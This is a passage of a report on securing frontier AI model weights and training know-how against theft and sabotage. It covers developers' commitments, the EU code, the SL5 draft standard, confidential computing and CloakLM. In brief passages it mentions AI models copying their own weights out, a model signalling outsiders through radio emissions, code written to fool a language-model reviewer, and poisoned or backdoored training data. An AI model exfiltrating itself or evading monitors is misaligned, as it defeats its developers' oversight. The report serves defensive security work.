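SL4 appears only in the industry column, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following that column. It gives a collective action problem as its reason. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. This argument partly applies to theft too, since a state that can't steal one company's weights may take an equivalent model from a less secure rival. But it is a better argument against pausing than against spending more on security. Anthropic can protect its own model from theft without anyone else's agreement, and while that model is the best in the world, no rival has an equivalent to steal.

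Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the company says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to one.

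In return, Anthropic added regular public reports on risk and a list of dated goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) has two main security goals. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements to its internal systems, an effort that it expanded in October 2026 to include the physical security of data centres. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. The timing is also a concern, because Anthropic thinks that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before the July deadline.

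### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compares the promises that OpenAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025, in the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Both frameworks use thresholds, as Anthropic does, and both attach safeguards to models that could help with mass-casualty weapons.

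Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for a model that substantially increases somebody's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Nevo pointed out that this would stop opportunistic professionals but not crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI's comparable threshold was a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terrorism. Nevo found that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes even for models that reached this threshold.

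Nevo co-wrote RAND's levels, so he naturally marks a company down for not using them. Either company may also have had much better security than it publicly promised. Developers have a decent reason to keep the details private, since attackers read these documents too, and Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap for this reason. But a developer can name the type of attacker it intends to stop without revealing how. Google DeepMind did so by choosing RAND's SL2, so an outsider can at least argue that this level is too low.

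The three companies' promises therefore aren't easy to rank. Anthropic gave the most detail about its controls, but its 2026 policy doesn't commit it to SL4 in any case. Google DeepMind named a security level for weapons risks, but that level is low. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI gave outsiders the least to check.

### Commitment 6 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", roughly meaning harm on a very large scale from the most capable models. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives those companies a way to show that they comply, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Its Commitment 6 covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft throughout a model's life, including before release.

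Under Measure 6.1, a company that signs the code must write down a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and what the code calls non-state external threats, which are groups whose size, time and budget almost exactly match RAND's OC3. It must also cover any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. These include states if the company expects one to attack, but the code doesn't specify when a company should expect that.

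"Insiders" is defined unusually broadly here to include senior managers, spies who got themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. The term also covers accidental leaks. Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, and that exclusion would be hard to express in a security goal that uses this definition.

Measure 6.2 requires safeguards that meet the goal. Appendix 4 lists them in five groups:

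- For general security, companies use strong login checks, email filtering, rules for portable drives and regular software updates.
- To protect unreleased weights, they keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy. They encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. They also use confidential computing where appropriate.
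- To harden the software that reads unreleased weights, they approve each person and program that needs access and check the list at least every six months. They review the code for leaks and use methods such as limits on how fast data can come out.
- Against insiders, they run background checks, train staff to report suspicious behaviour, isolate models in sandboxes and check training data for tampering.
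- To find out whether all this works, they use outside reviews, staged attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, and integrity tests of their own staff.

The list mixes RAND's levels. It must cover SL3 attackers, but it includes confidential computing and hardware limits on output, which RAND put at SL4. A company can depart from the list if an alternative serves the same purpose, and can phase in the safeguards as a model becomes more capable. This flexibility is sensible because the field changes so fast, but it means two companies could sign the same commitment and end up with very different protection.

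A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free. The test is hard to apply because a model can be worse than the best open-weight model at programming but better at biology, and the code doesn't explain how to weigh one ability against another. The exemption also applies to protections against threats other than theft. For example, an attacker could do real damage by tampering with an older model that a company has built into its internal systems, even if a better model is available to download.

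For models that aren't exempt, the duty lasts until the weights are available for public download or the company has securely deleted them. A company that withdraws a model from sale but keeps the weights must therefore go on guarding them. The code doesn't specify who must have made the weights public. Read literally, it would end the duty after a leak as well as after an approved release. This is harsh on the victims of the leak, but guarding the original weights would achieve little by then.

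### What level developers have reached

Most public estimates of how well AI models are protected come from people with a stake in the answer. When RAND published its levels in 2024, many of its experts believed that AI companies and others already had many of the measures in place, especially the lower-level ones. Anthropic says that it hopes and expects its ASL-3 protections to keep its weights highly protected against most attackers, but that it can't promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Protection against most attackers is a weak standard because most attackers are amateurs.

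The lowest recent estimate, in the unverified Financial Times report described earlier, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or below, which fits Anthropic's admission about state hackers. There is hardly any disagreement about SL5, the top of the scale. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and Nevo later wrote that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI systems and also defend them against a state's top-priority operation. SL3 or a little below is probably a reasonable guess for the leading companies, but none of these estimates comes from a published independent test against RAND's benchmarks.

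### Whether to prepare for SL5 now

Nevo argues for starting now because, if American national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. He wants the US government to develop the tools for SL5 without yet deciding whether to use them. The work would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, a pilot facility could also house a model that turned out, after training, to be too dangerous to keep anywhere else. A full-scale secure data centre would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

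He doesn't expect companies to do this on their own, because most of the harm would fall on others and a company that spends heavily on security loses ground to rivals that don't.

The early steps look like good value. If Anthropic's forecast of automated research in early 2027 is even roughly right, a data centre started once the need is obvious will be finished too late. Even if the forecast is wrong by five years, the studies and pilots will have cost little compared with the full facility. The case for building that facility today is much weaker, partly because AI chips change quickly and a secure design for this year's hardware may not suit the next generation.

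Some security experts doubt that the effort could succeed. A model's chips have to read its weights to answer a question, so the weights can't stay locked away while the model is in use. A commercial model also has to receive requests from the internet. RAND accepted much of this. It wrote that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark keeps weights on an isolated network "except for production use", a very large exception for a company that sells access to its models. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and offer only the few functions needed to run a model.

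Security can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Even a leading state can mount few OC5 operations, so a developer that stops the state's ordinary operations forces it to use one of its best on a single model instead of on another target. This is a good answer to the claim that strong security is pointless, but it supports SL4 more clearly than SL5, because SL4 already stops most of the ordinary operations.

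### What strong security costs in research speed

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. At SL5, for example, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault, even while customers waited. RAND thought more tightly controlled software for working with the weights could remove much of the conflict.

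Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to measure how much extreme security would slow research. The company planned to build a very small imitation of its research environment, with isolated networks and a few tightly limited remote connections. In May 2026, it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could concentrate on general hardening. It also said that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

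By October, Anthropic sounded more hopeful. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them, had started putting some of the controls into production, and planned to run trained models in isolated environments soon. It hadn't focused on corresponding physical security, and it gave no figure for lost productivity. The project is some evidence that a company can run trained models in isolation, but weaker evidence that it can isolate research and training, where staff change the code every day.

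A company might still hesitate because strict security can slow research. Suppose it slows research by 10%, leaving the developer 1.2 months behind where it would have been after a year. Suppose also that the developer leads its nearest rival by four months and would lose that entire lead if the rival stole its model. Security that prevented every theft would then increase the developer's expected lead only if the yearly chance of theft was above 30%, because 30% of four months is 1.2 months. With a 12-month lead, the threshold would fall to 10%. These figures are invented, and the calculation covers only the developer's competitive position. Including the harm to everybody else from a stolen model could make strict security worthwhile at a lower chance of theft.

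### How long a secret lasts

Open-weight models raise a different objection to SL5. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that they trail the frontier by about four months. AISI's comparison on narrow cyber tasks suggests a similar lag. If anyone can download an equivalent model four months later, tens of billions of dollars buy only a few months of secrecy. The EU exemption follows the same reasoning by ending a developer's duty to guard a model once a better one can be freely downloaded.

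Distillation shortens the period further, because a rival can start as soon as a model goes on sale. Anthropic's ASL-2 standard, the level below ASL-3, included a commitment to protect against distillation until October 2024, when Anthropic removed it, saying the models under that standard weren't yet dangerous.

One reply from supporters of stronger security is that four months can matter a great deal. At Anthropic's threshold, where progress is twice as fast, a four-month lead would contain as much progress as eight months do now, and defenders could use the time to fix software or prepare for a new biological threat. This argument is convincing for a model that speeds up research or finds software flaws, but less so for an ordinary chatbot that is slightly better than the previous one.

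They can also point out that the lag isn't fixed. It is measured between models that the public can use, while the models most worth stealing may still be in training or restricted to a few partners, so a distiller can't simply open thousands of accounts to copy them. If open-weight developers keep up partly by distilling closed models, better checks on customers would lengthen the lag. Developers may also decide against open release. Zhipu held GLM-5.3 back only briefly, but a developer or its government might withhold a more dangerous model permanently. None of this is certain, but a security plan that takes years to carry out has to allow for a lag of 12 months as well as one of four months.

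The best reply is that an attacker who can reach the weights may be able to sabotage them as well as copy them, and could plant a hidden flaw for use in a war. Protection against sabotage remains useful however quickly open-weight models catch up, because a free download of an equivalent model doesn't protect the customers of the altered one. In its other experimental security project, which addresses this danger, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers came from a particular set of weights. It also now attaches a cryptographic signature to all of its internal model traffic. The signatures have so far revealed one fault, which was harmless.

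## Secure networks, buildings and chips for training and research

A developer can mostly use the same measures against ordinary criminals as a bank or a software company does. A group of AI and security specialists has drafted a much stricter design, meant to stop an operation that a state treats as a top priority, which puts the most capable models on a network with no connection to the internet.

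### Measures in ordinary use

The simplest rule is to keep weights off laptops. On a managed laptop, the company decides which programs can run, installs updates and can erase the machine remotely if somebody loses it. But staff still carry the laptop through airports and cafes, and RAND ruled out storing weights on laptops from SL2 upwards. As of May 2025, AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, according to Thiergart (2025) in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, though she expected the practice to become less common.

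The main principle inside the data centre is to keep computer systems separate. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, divides them into four zones. Requests from staff and customers come in through the access zone, which checks who sent them. The computing zone contains the chips that train and run models, the storage zone contains the weights and training data, and administrators control everything from the management zone. A hacker who takes over the access zone then still has to break into the storage zone to reach the weights.

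A developer can keep research on a separate network from production (the servers that handle customers' requests). Production servers have to accept requests from the internet, and researchers change their code every day. If both share a network, an attacker who exploits a weakness in one can more easily reach the other.

The developer stores the weights in one location, with one list of people who can read them, instead of leaving copies scattered through researchers' folders. The weights are encrypted both on the disk ("at rest") and on the way to the chips ("in transit"). Anyone with the key could decrypt the file, so the developer keeps the key in a dedicated hardware device that uses it on request but never reveals it. Somebody who steals the disk then can't read the weights, but an attacker who takes over an account with permission to decrypt them can still get them without seeing the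 key.

Logging helps detect stolen accounts. If the system records every read of the weights, security staff can notice when an account that normally loads a small part of a model suddenly copies all of it. The log has to be stored where the account's owner can't edit it. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend "zero trust", in which the system checks every request as if it came from an intruder, even when it comes from inside the network.

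### Where general standards fall short

Most of these measures come from general security standards, and some of the assumptions behind those standards don't hold for a training cluster. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026), a study from the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, compares widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that has one owner and only trains frontier models. The standards include NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. The study concludes that they work well in ordinary data centres but were not written with AI training in mind.

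General security standards focus on traffic that crosses the boundary of the data centre, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, large amounts of data also pass between chips inside the building, over networks that have no point where a security team could inspect it. Responding to an intruder is also harder. Office staff can unplug a suspicious machine, but unplugging one in a training cluster may stop a run and waste expensive computing time.

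Checkpoints are also vulnerable. If an attacker alters one and training restarts from it, the alteration could end up in the finished model. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in these data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so developers have to save checkpoints often. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't cover checkpoints well enough, and it recommends strong access controls on checkpoint storage and checks that nobody has altered the files.

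The study also recommends giving the management network the highest level of protection. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can install firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. An attacker who takes over the management network could therefore spread from server to server and install malicious firmware, which can survive even if administrators reinstall the operating system or replace the disk.

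Official guidance is at an early stage. Guo and Tomlinson, whose draft appeared in July 2026, found no established standards specifically for AI data centres. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the guidance is voluntary but could become a condition of government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. The draft leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to a separate initiative. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies that train models on controls in 18 areas.

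### A network designed to stop states

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers networks, buildings, chips, suppliers and staff. Version 0.1 was published in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together people from AI companies, data centres and government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's mission is to make SL5 possible for American developers, so that they could put it in place within three to six months of choosing to. The target date is 2028 or 2029. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and working towards SL3.

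The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning it takes controls from that catalogue and adds stricter instructions. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended the same approach a few weeks earlier. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and redesigning chips. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

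A company first decides which of its models need this protection. These "covered models" run on an air-gapped network, which the draft calls the SL5 network. It is cut off from outside networks but can span several buildings joined by encrypted links.

The SL5 network contains weight enclaves, which hold covered models' weights and the few systems that have to read them. Training a covered model, running it and studying its inner workings all take place in an enclave, while other research happens on the wider network. An enclave runs only approved software, and its hardware limits how much data can leave it.

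The SL5 network has no publicly accessible systems, so a company couldn't sell access to a covered model over the internet. RAND's description of SL5 made an exception for serving customers, but this draft doesn't. Thiergart and colleagues are planning for a company whose models do most of its research, and they expect it to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The draft lets the company decide which models to designate as covered, and a company that still depends on customers' fees would have a strong reason not to designate its best one.

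### Rooms built for secrets

All of the SL5 network's hardware, including researchers' workstations, must be in "Red Zones". These must meet a subset of ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from following a colleague in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

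Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal the data it is processing. The draft therefore requires shielding around the whole room and further shielding around racks that process covered models. The rack shielding has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, though Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether racks need that much. They also worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary these signals to communicate with somebody outside.

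Developers also have to persuade their staff to work in such rooms. Thiergart said in her talk that she thought it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to be near the data centres. The draft addresses this by allowing Red Zone offices in cities such as San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so an attacker who knows of a flaw in one still has to defeat the other. Cables carrying traffic from an enclave out of a Red Zone also need physical protection, such as hardened and alarmed pipes, even though the traffic is encrypted. The usual rules for rooms used for secret work require this only for unencrypted traffic.

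The company's own security chief or site security manager decides whether a room meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much assurance a company's certificate of its own building provides. Their doubt seems justified, since the person signing works for a company that loses money while the building stands empty.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether she can tell from activity inside a covered model when it is about to give a false answer. She has to read the numbers the model computes at each layer (a stage of its calculation), so her program must run beside the weights. This example follows the draft's procedure, but the sizes and times are invented.

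A researcher leaves her phone outside, passes through the mantrap and sits down at a workstation. Unless she has the highest of the draft's five staff clearances, someone who has it must escort her while she is in the room. This clearance is meant for the few people who look after the weights, but read literally, the rule requires a company to either give it to nearly every researcher or employ many escorts. A later version will probably have to change the rule.

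She writes her program on the wider SL5 network and tries it on a smaller, less sensitive model. This is fairly quick because the draft lets staff run code there before anyone has fully reviewed it, as long as the code stays in a confined environment. Then she needs a free software library from the internet. Somebody has to copy it into a separate staging area, where it waits for screening.

When a researcher's program works, she submits it for testing. Reviewers look for mistakes and hidden ways of leaking data, then add a digital signature, which is a code calculated from both the file and a secret key. If anybody changes a single character of the program, the signature no longer matches. Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must have the highest clearance.

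The program crashes in the enclave because the covered model has more layers than the small one. Normally she would open an interactive session, look at the values and fix the problem in a minute. The draft bans interactive coding in enclaves, so she has to correct the program outside and get a new signature. If testing and signing take half a day, ten corrections take five working days instead of an afternoon.

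Finally, she needs her results. She has asked the model 10,000 questions, with answers of 100 tokens each, and at every token each of the model's 100 layers produces 10,000 numbers of two bytes:

10,000 × 100 × 100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

This is as much data as the weights of a trillion-parameter model in the same format. A limit on outgoing data loose enough to let her raw results out quickly would let the weights out just as quickly. So her program has to analyse the numbers inside the enclave and send out only one accuracy score per layer, a few hundred bytes in total. If the score for layer 40 looks odd, she can't scroll through the data to see why. She has to write another program and get it tested and signed.

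This delay would affect exploratory research most, because researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they see it. It would affect a training run that uses the same signed program for weeks much less. The draft contains no measurements of the delay, so readers can't tell whether research would slow by 5% or by half.

A company could have AI models review routine changes to save time, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers can write code designed to fool a language model reviewer. They also suggest having a covered model in the enclave plan an experiment and send out only the plan, for less capable models on the wider network to carry out. This saves bandwidth, but it works only for experiments that don't need the covered model's weights.

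### How a chip can keep data from its own server

In a normal set-up, a hacker who controls a server's operating system can copy the model weights from the memory of its AI chip, even if the room is locked and the programs are signed. The server contains the AI chip, also called an accelerator, and an ordinary processor, called the host. The host runs the operating system, feeds data to the chip and can read the chip's memory.

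Confidential computing is a way to use a host without trusting it. Under the SL5 draft, it would work like this:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that its manufacturer signed its firmware. It also records which software it started with.
2. The chip signs this record with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This is attestation. The system that holds the weights checks the signature and the record, and sends nothing to an unknown chip or one with the wrong firmware.
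3. The weights travel to the chip in encrypted form. The host passes them along but can't read them.
4. The chip shuts the host out of part of its memory and then decrypts the weights there.
5. The chip runs signed programs on the weights. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it encrypts that data as well.
6. The chip encrypts the results, and only then lets the host back into that part of its memory.

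The order matters because a compromised host could copy the weights if the chip decrypted them even a moment before shutting the host out.

Attestation shows that a genuine chip started with approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has attached a probe to the chip. Because the chip has to work on unencrypted data, the draft also calls for physical protection that detects tampering and may erase the data in response.

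### What current chips can't do

Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips fall short of this design. Blackwell chips from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, rely on a protected area of the host computer's processor to isolate memory and check code. The draft requires the chip to do both itself, so that a flaw in that processor can't expose the weights. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their confidential computing products are meant to stop.

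*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes further limits. The chip's main memory holds the weights unencrypted, because decrypting them at every read would be far too slow. Only access rules protect them there, so an attacker who can probe the hardware directly may still be able to read them. The protection also ends at the edge of the manufacturer's own chip-to-chip network, so it doesn't encrypt traffic that crosses ordinary connections between racks. It fails if even one machine lacks the feature. The paper cites added delays of roughly 10% to 20% and concludes that most companies run their models without the protection.

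Even if a chip runs only signed code and each operation is harmless by itself, a compromised host might run the operations in an unusual order that moves the weights somewhere it can read them. Current chips have no defence against this. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip's firmware accepts operations only in an approved sequence. Developers could instead merge many small operations into one large program and verify it as a whole. This wouldn't require the manufacturer's help, but the software would be harder to write.

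Closing the other gaps requires new chips. Engineers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues expect this to take years, so a developer that wants these features in 2028 needs to start negotiating now. Its bargaining position may be weak. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA has about 92% of the market, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have little leverage over so few suppliers. Google designs its own AI chips, so adding these features should be easier for it than for a company that buys all its chips from NVIDIA.

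### CloakLM, a software alternative

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM in 2026 for companies that run models on rented chips in other people's data centres. It disguises how the weights are arranged and needs no new hardware. Software normally loads a model's layers in order and stores each one in an unbroken stretch of memory. An attacker who copies the raw memory, or taps the connection between host and chip, can use this order to rebuild the model.

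CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across the chip's memory in two-megabyte blocks. It can scatter them again later, in case somebody is watching for a long time. It also fills the connection with dummy traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data through it. The software running the model keeps a map of where the weights are, so the model's answers don't change.

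The researchers tested this by copying a chip's memory and trying different arrangements of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it. They also simulated a tap on the connection, using a small model that sorts inputs into two classes. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

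The measured cost was small:

| | Added time |
|---|---|
| Loading a model with 8 billion parameters | 9.1 seconds |
| Loading a model with 30 billion parameters | 35.5 seconds |
| Scattering the memory once | About 1.5 seconds per chip |
| Answering requests between scatterings | None that the researchers could measure |

Jain and colleagues report that loading takes about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take an extra 37 minutes to load over a single connection, though a developer would normally use many connections at once. Frequent scattering slowed the system down.

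A state would be a much tougher opponent than the attackers in these tests. CloakLM leaves the numbers inside each block readable, so a skilled attacker might find ways to tell which blocks fit together without trying every possible arrangement. Jain and colleagues want rebuilding a model to cost more than training a new one, but eight hours of failed attempts are far from proof that it would.

CloakLM also requires a fully trusted host, so it doesn't help against a hacker who has taken over the operating system, the main threat that confidential computing addresses. The largest model in the tests had 30 billion parameters, and the method doesn't cover training. The paper presents it as a complement to confidential computing. For a company whose chips lack confidential computing, it looks like a cheap extra obstacle, but SL5 requires much more.

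### Hardware and data from outside

An air-gapped network still needs chips, cables and training data, and an attacker can hide something malicious in any of them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy think tank IAPS, warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China and recommends moving their production to more trusted countries. Thiergart argued in her talk that there isn't time to move the supply chain onshore, so developers need other controls to compensate.

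The SL5 draft calls for companies to list their suppliers by importance, assess them continuously and pass the same requirements down to subcontractors. Staff would inspect critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They would also test a sample of AI chips to check that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

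Testing a random sample of chips is a good way to find a design flaw that every chip shares, but a poor way to find sabotage of a few chips. If an attacker altered ten chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the company tested 1,000 at random, the company would have about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Even if it picked one, it might miss the alteration if the chip behaved normally in the test.

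Training data is even harder to check, because people can hide attacks in ordinary text, images or code. An outsider can plant doctored examples by publishing them on a web page. Under the draft, all outside data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the company's internal systems. Software screens it there and quarantines anything suspicious for people to review. The company also records which version of the software screened which data, so it can screen the data again when detection improves.

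People could review only a small part of the data. Suppose a company collects ten trillion tokens and its software flags one in every 10,000. Reviewers would then have a billion tokens to read, or roughly 750 million words. At 250 words a minute, that would take 25 people a working year. The draft allows reviewers to read a sample instead, but then only the software would have checked most of the flagged data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that a real solution needs a research breakthrough. For now, the screening probably catches careless attackers but misses the ones SL5 is supposed to stop.

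### Training across several sites

Developers sometimes train one model in several data centres at once because a single site can run short of power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train together in nearly real time. They warn that attackers can intercept the traffic on such connections.

For covered models, the SL5 draft effectively rules this out. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and enclaves can't connect to each other directly. Any transfer above the limit on outgoing data must use encrypted drives.

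In a common method of training a model across several sites, each site calculates corrections to the weights from its own share of the data, and the sites combine their corrections before taking the next step. Each weight needs its own correction, so for a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per correction, each site must send two terabytes per step unless it compresses them. A connection fast enough to do this could also be used to steal the whole model in the time one step takes.

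Couriers can carry as many drives as necessary, but they are slow. Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps and the sites can exchange drives once a day. If they had to exchange drives after every step, the run would take 274 years. If each site could work alone for 1,000 steps at a time, the run would need only 100 exchanges and could finish in a little over three months.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest a similar approach for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. The sites would exchange their corrections on storage drives once a day. The researchers call this idea speculative, and the finished model might be worse because the sites' versions drift apart between exchanges.

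The rule could change in a later version. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance connection even against a state. If so, the draft might allow faster links between enclaves. But encryption only stops people who tap the cable. In this method, each site has its own copy of the weights, so an attacker could instead break into whichever site has the weakest security.

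The single-site rule restricts other work less. A developer can train a model in one place and then send the finished weights to other enclaves on encrypted drives, once for each new version. Researchers can work from distant offices because their programs and summary results are small. The rule would most restrict the largest training runs. Under version 0.1, a developer would have to fit each one into a single site, and the power and cooling available there would limit how large a covered model it could train.

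## Storing confidential documents and limiting who can read them

An employee can memorize a training technique, which makes it harder to guard than a file of weights. RAND calls such techniques "algorithmic insights", meaning new methods and design know-how that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build and run. The term covers ways to design and train a model, improve it after training, and serve it to users efficiently. It doesn't cover weights, raw data or anything already public.

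Written know-how takes up far less storage than model weights. A 5,000-word training recipe is about 30 kilobytes, so a two-terabyte model is roughly 67 million times as large. If a developer slowed its outgoing connection until sending the model took a year, sending the recipe would still take only about half a second.

The same know-how may be in source code, design notes, experiment logs, chat messages, slides for managers and the memories of everyone who worked on it. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but its researchers can't work without reading, discussing and changing their methods. Outsiders can sometimes also work out a technique from the finished product.

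RAND found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. Experts at its workshop thought an idea as simple as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

### What a stolen technique is worth

RAND cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to train a language model of a given ability about every eight months. At that rate, a recipe that halves a rival's training costs is worth about eight months of ordinary progress. It saves the rival $500 million on a billion-dollar training run. The rival can also use the recipe again on the next run, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will be out of date in a year or two.

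A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a training recipe, so a hobbyist who steals one can do little except sell it. Techniques for improving a finished model are more worrying because many are cheap to apply, and a small group could use them on an open-weight model downloaded for free.

Some secrets stay valuable for years, while others lose their value within weeks because another company finds the same idea or a better one replaces it. A developer should consider how long a secret is likely to stay valuable when deciding what to protect. For example, it would be wasteful to spend six months building a secure room for an idea that rivals will probably publish in three months.

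### How RAND studied the threat

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published on 20 July 2026, extends the method of the earlier weights study to know-how. RAND's researchers consulted 20 experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half through written worksheets, and interviewed eight people at greater length. The researchers then compared the experts' ratings of attackers with their ratings of defences to find levels of protection that were too weak or too strict.

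The result was a list of 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. The two lists put their emphasis in different places:

| Category | Vectors for weights | Vectors for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
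| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |

The first four categories, which mostly concern breaking into computers, shrink from 15 vectors to 10. The categories for surveillance and other unusual access, physical access, and human intelligence together grow from 15 to 25. Some of this change is regrouping, since RAND counts only six vectors as new. The six are watching or listening from outside a building, doing so from inside it, reading over somebody's shoulder, drawing out secrets in friendly conversation, former employees, and training data that makes a model leak secrets later.

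Reading over someone's shoulder is an effective way to steal a diagram, though not model weights. RAND cites a 2016 experiment in which hired testers walked into 46 companies in eight countries and tried to see sensitive information. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes.

The experts thought that every class of attacker, even amateurs, could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, compromised open-source software, gullible staff and former employees. They gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which includes learning secrets from staff who reveal them at conferences without realising it.

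The study drew on 20 experts, compared with 32 for RAND's study on weights. RAND lists only one of the 20 under AI research, so the people whose work the strictest measures would disrupt had very little say. RAND published the feasibility score for each attack vector in the weights study but not in this one, so readers can't check how much the experts agreed.

### The five insight security levels

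RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each includes everything in the levels below it and the matching protections for weights:

| Level | Some controls that the level adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on staff computers; test versions of models kept off the public internet; confidentiality agreements that cover know-how |
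| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; encrypted disks; security training; formal procedures for leavers; a safe way to report concerns |
| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels; separate compartments with codenames; temporary access for administrators; software that blocks suspicious transfers; no personal devices |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people to open the most sensitive material; soundproof rooms; searches at the exit; limits on foreign travel |
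| ISL5 | Government-style security clearance; no remote work; no access to more than one top compartment; possibly living quarters on site |

The main idea is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups so that nobody can read them all. A company might keep its model designs in one compartment and its data-cleaning methods in another. A thief who gets into only one can't copy the company's whole method for building models.

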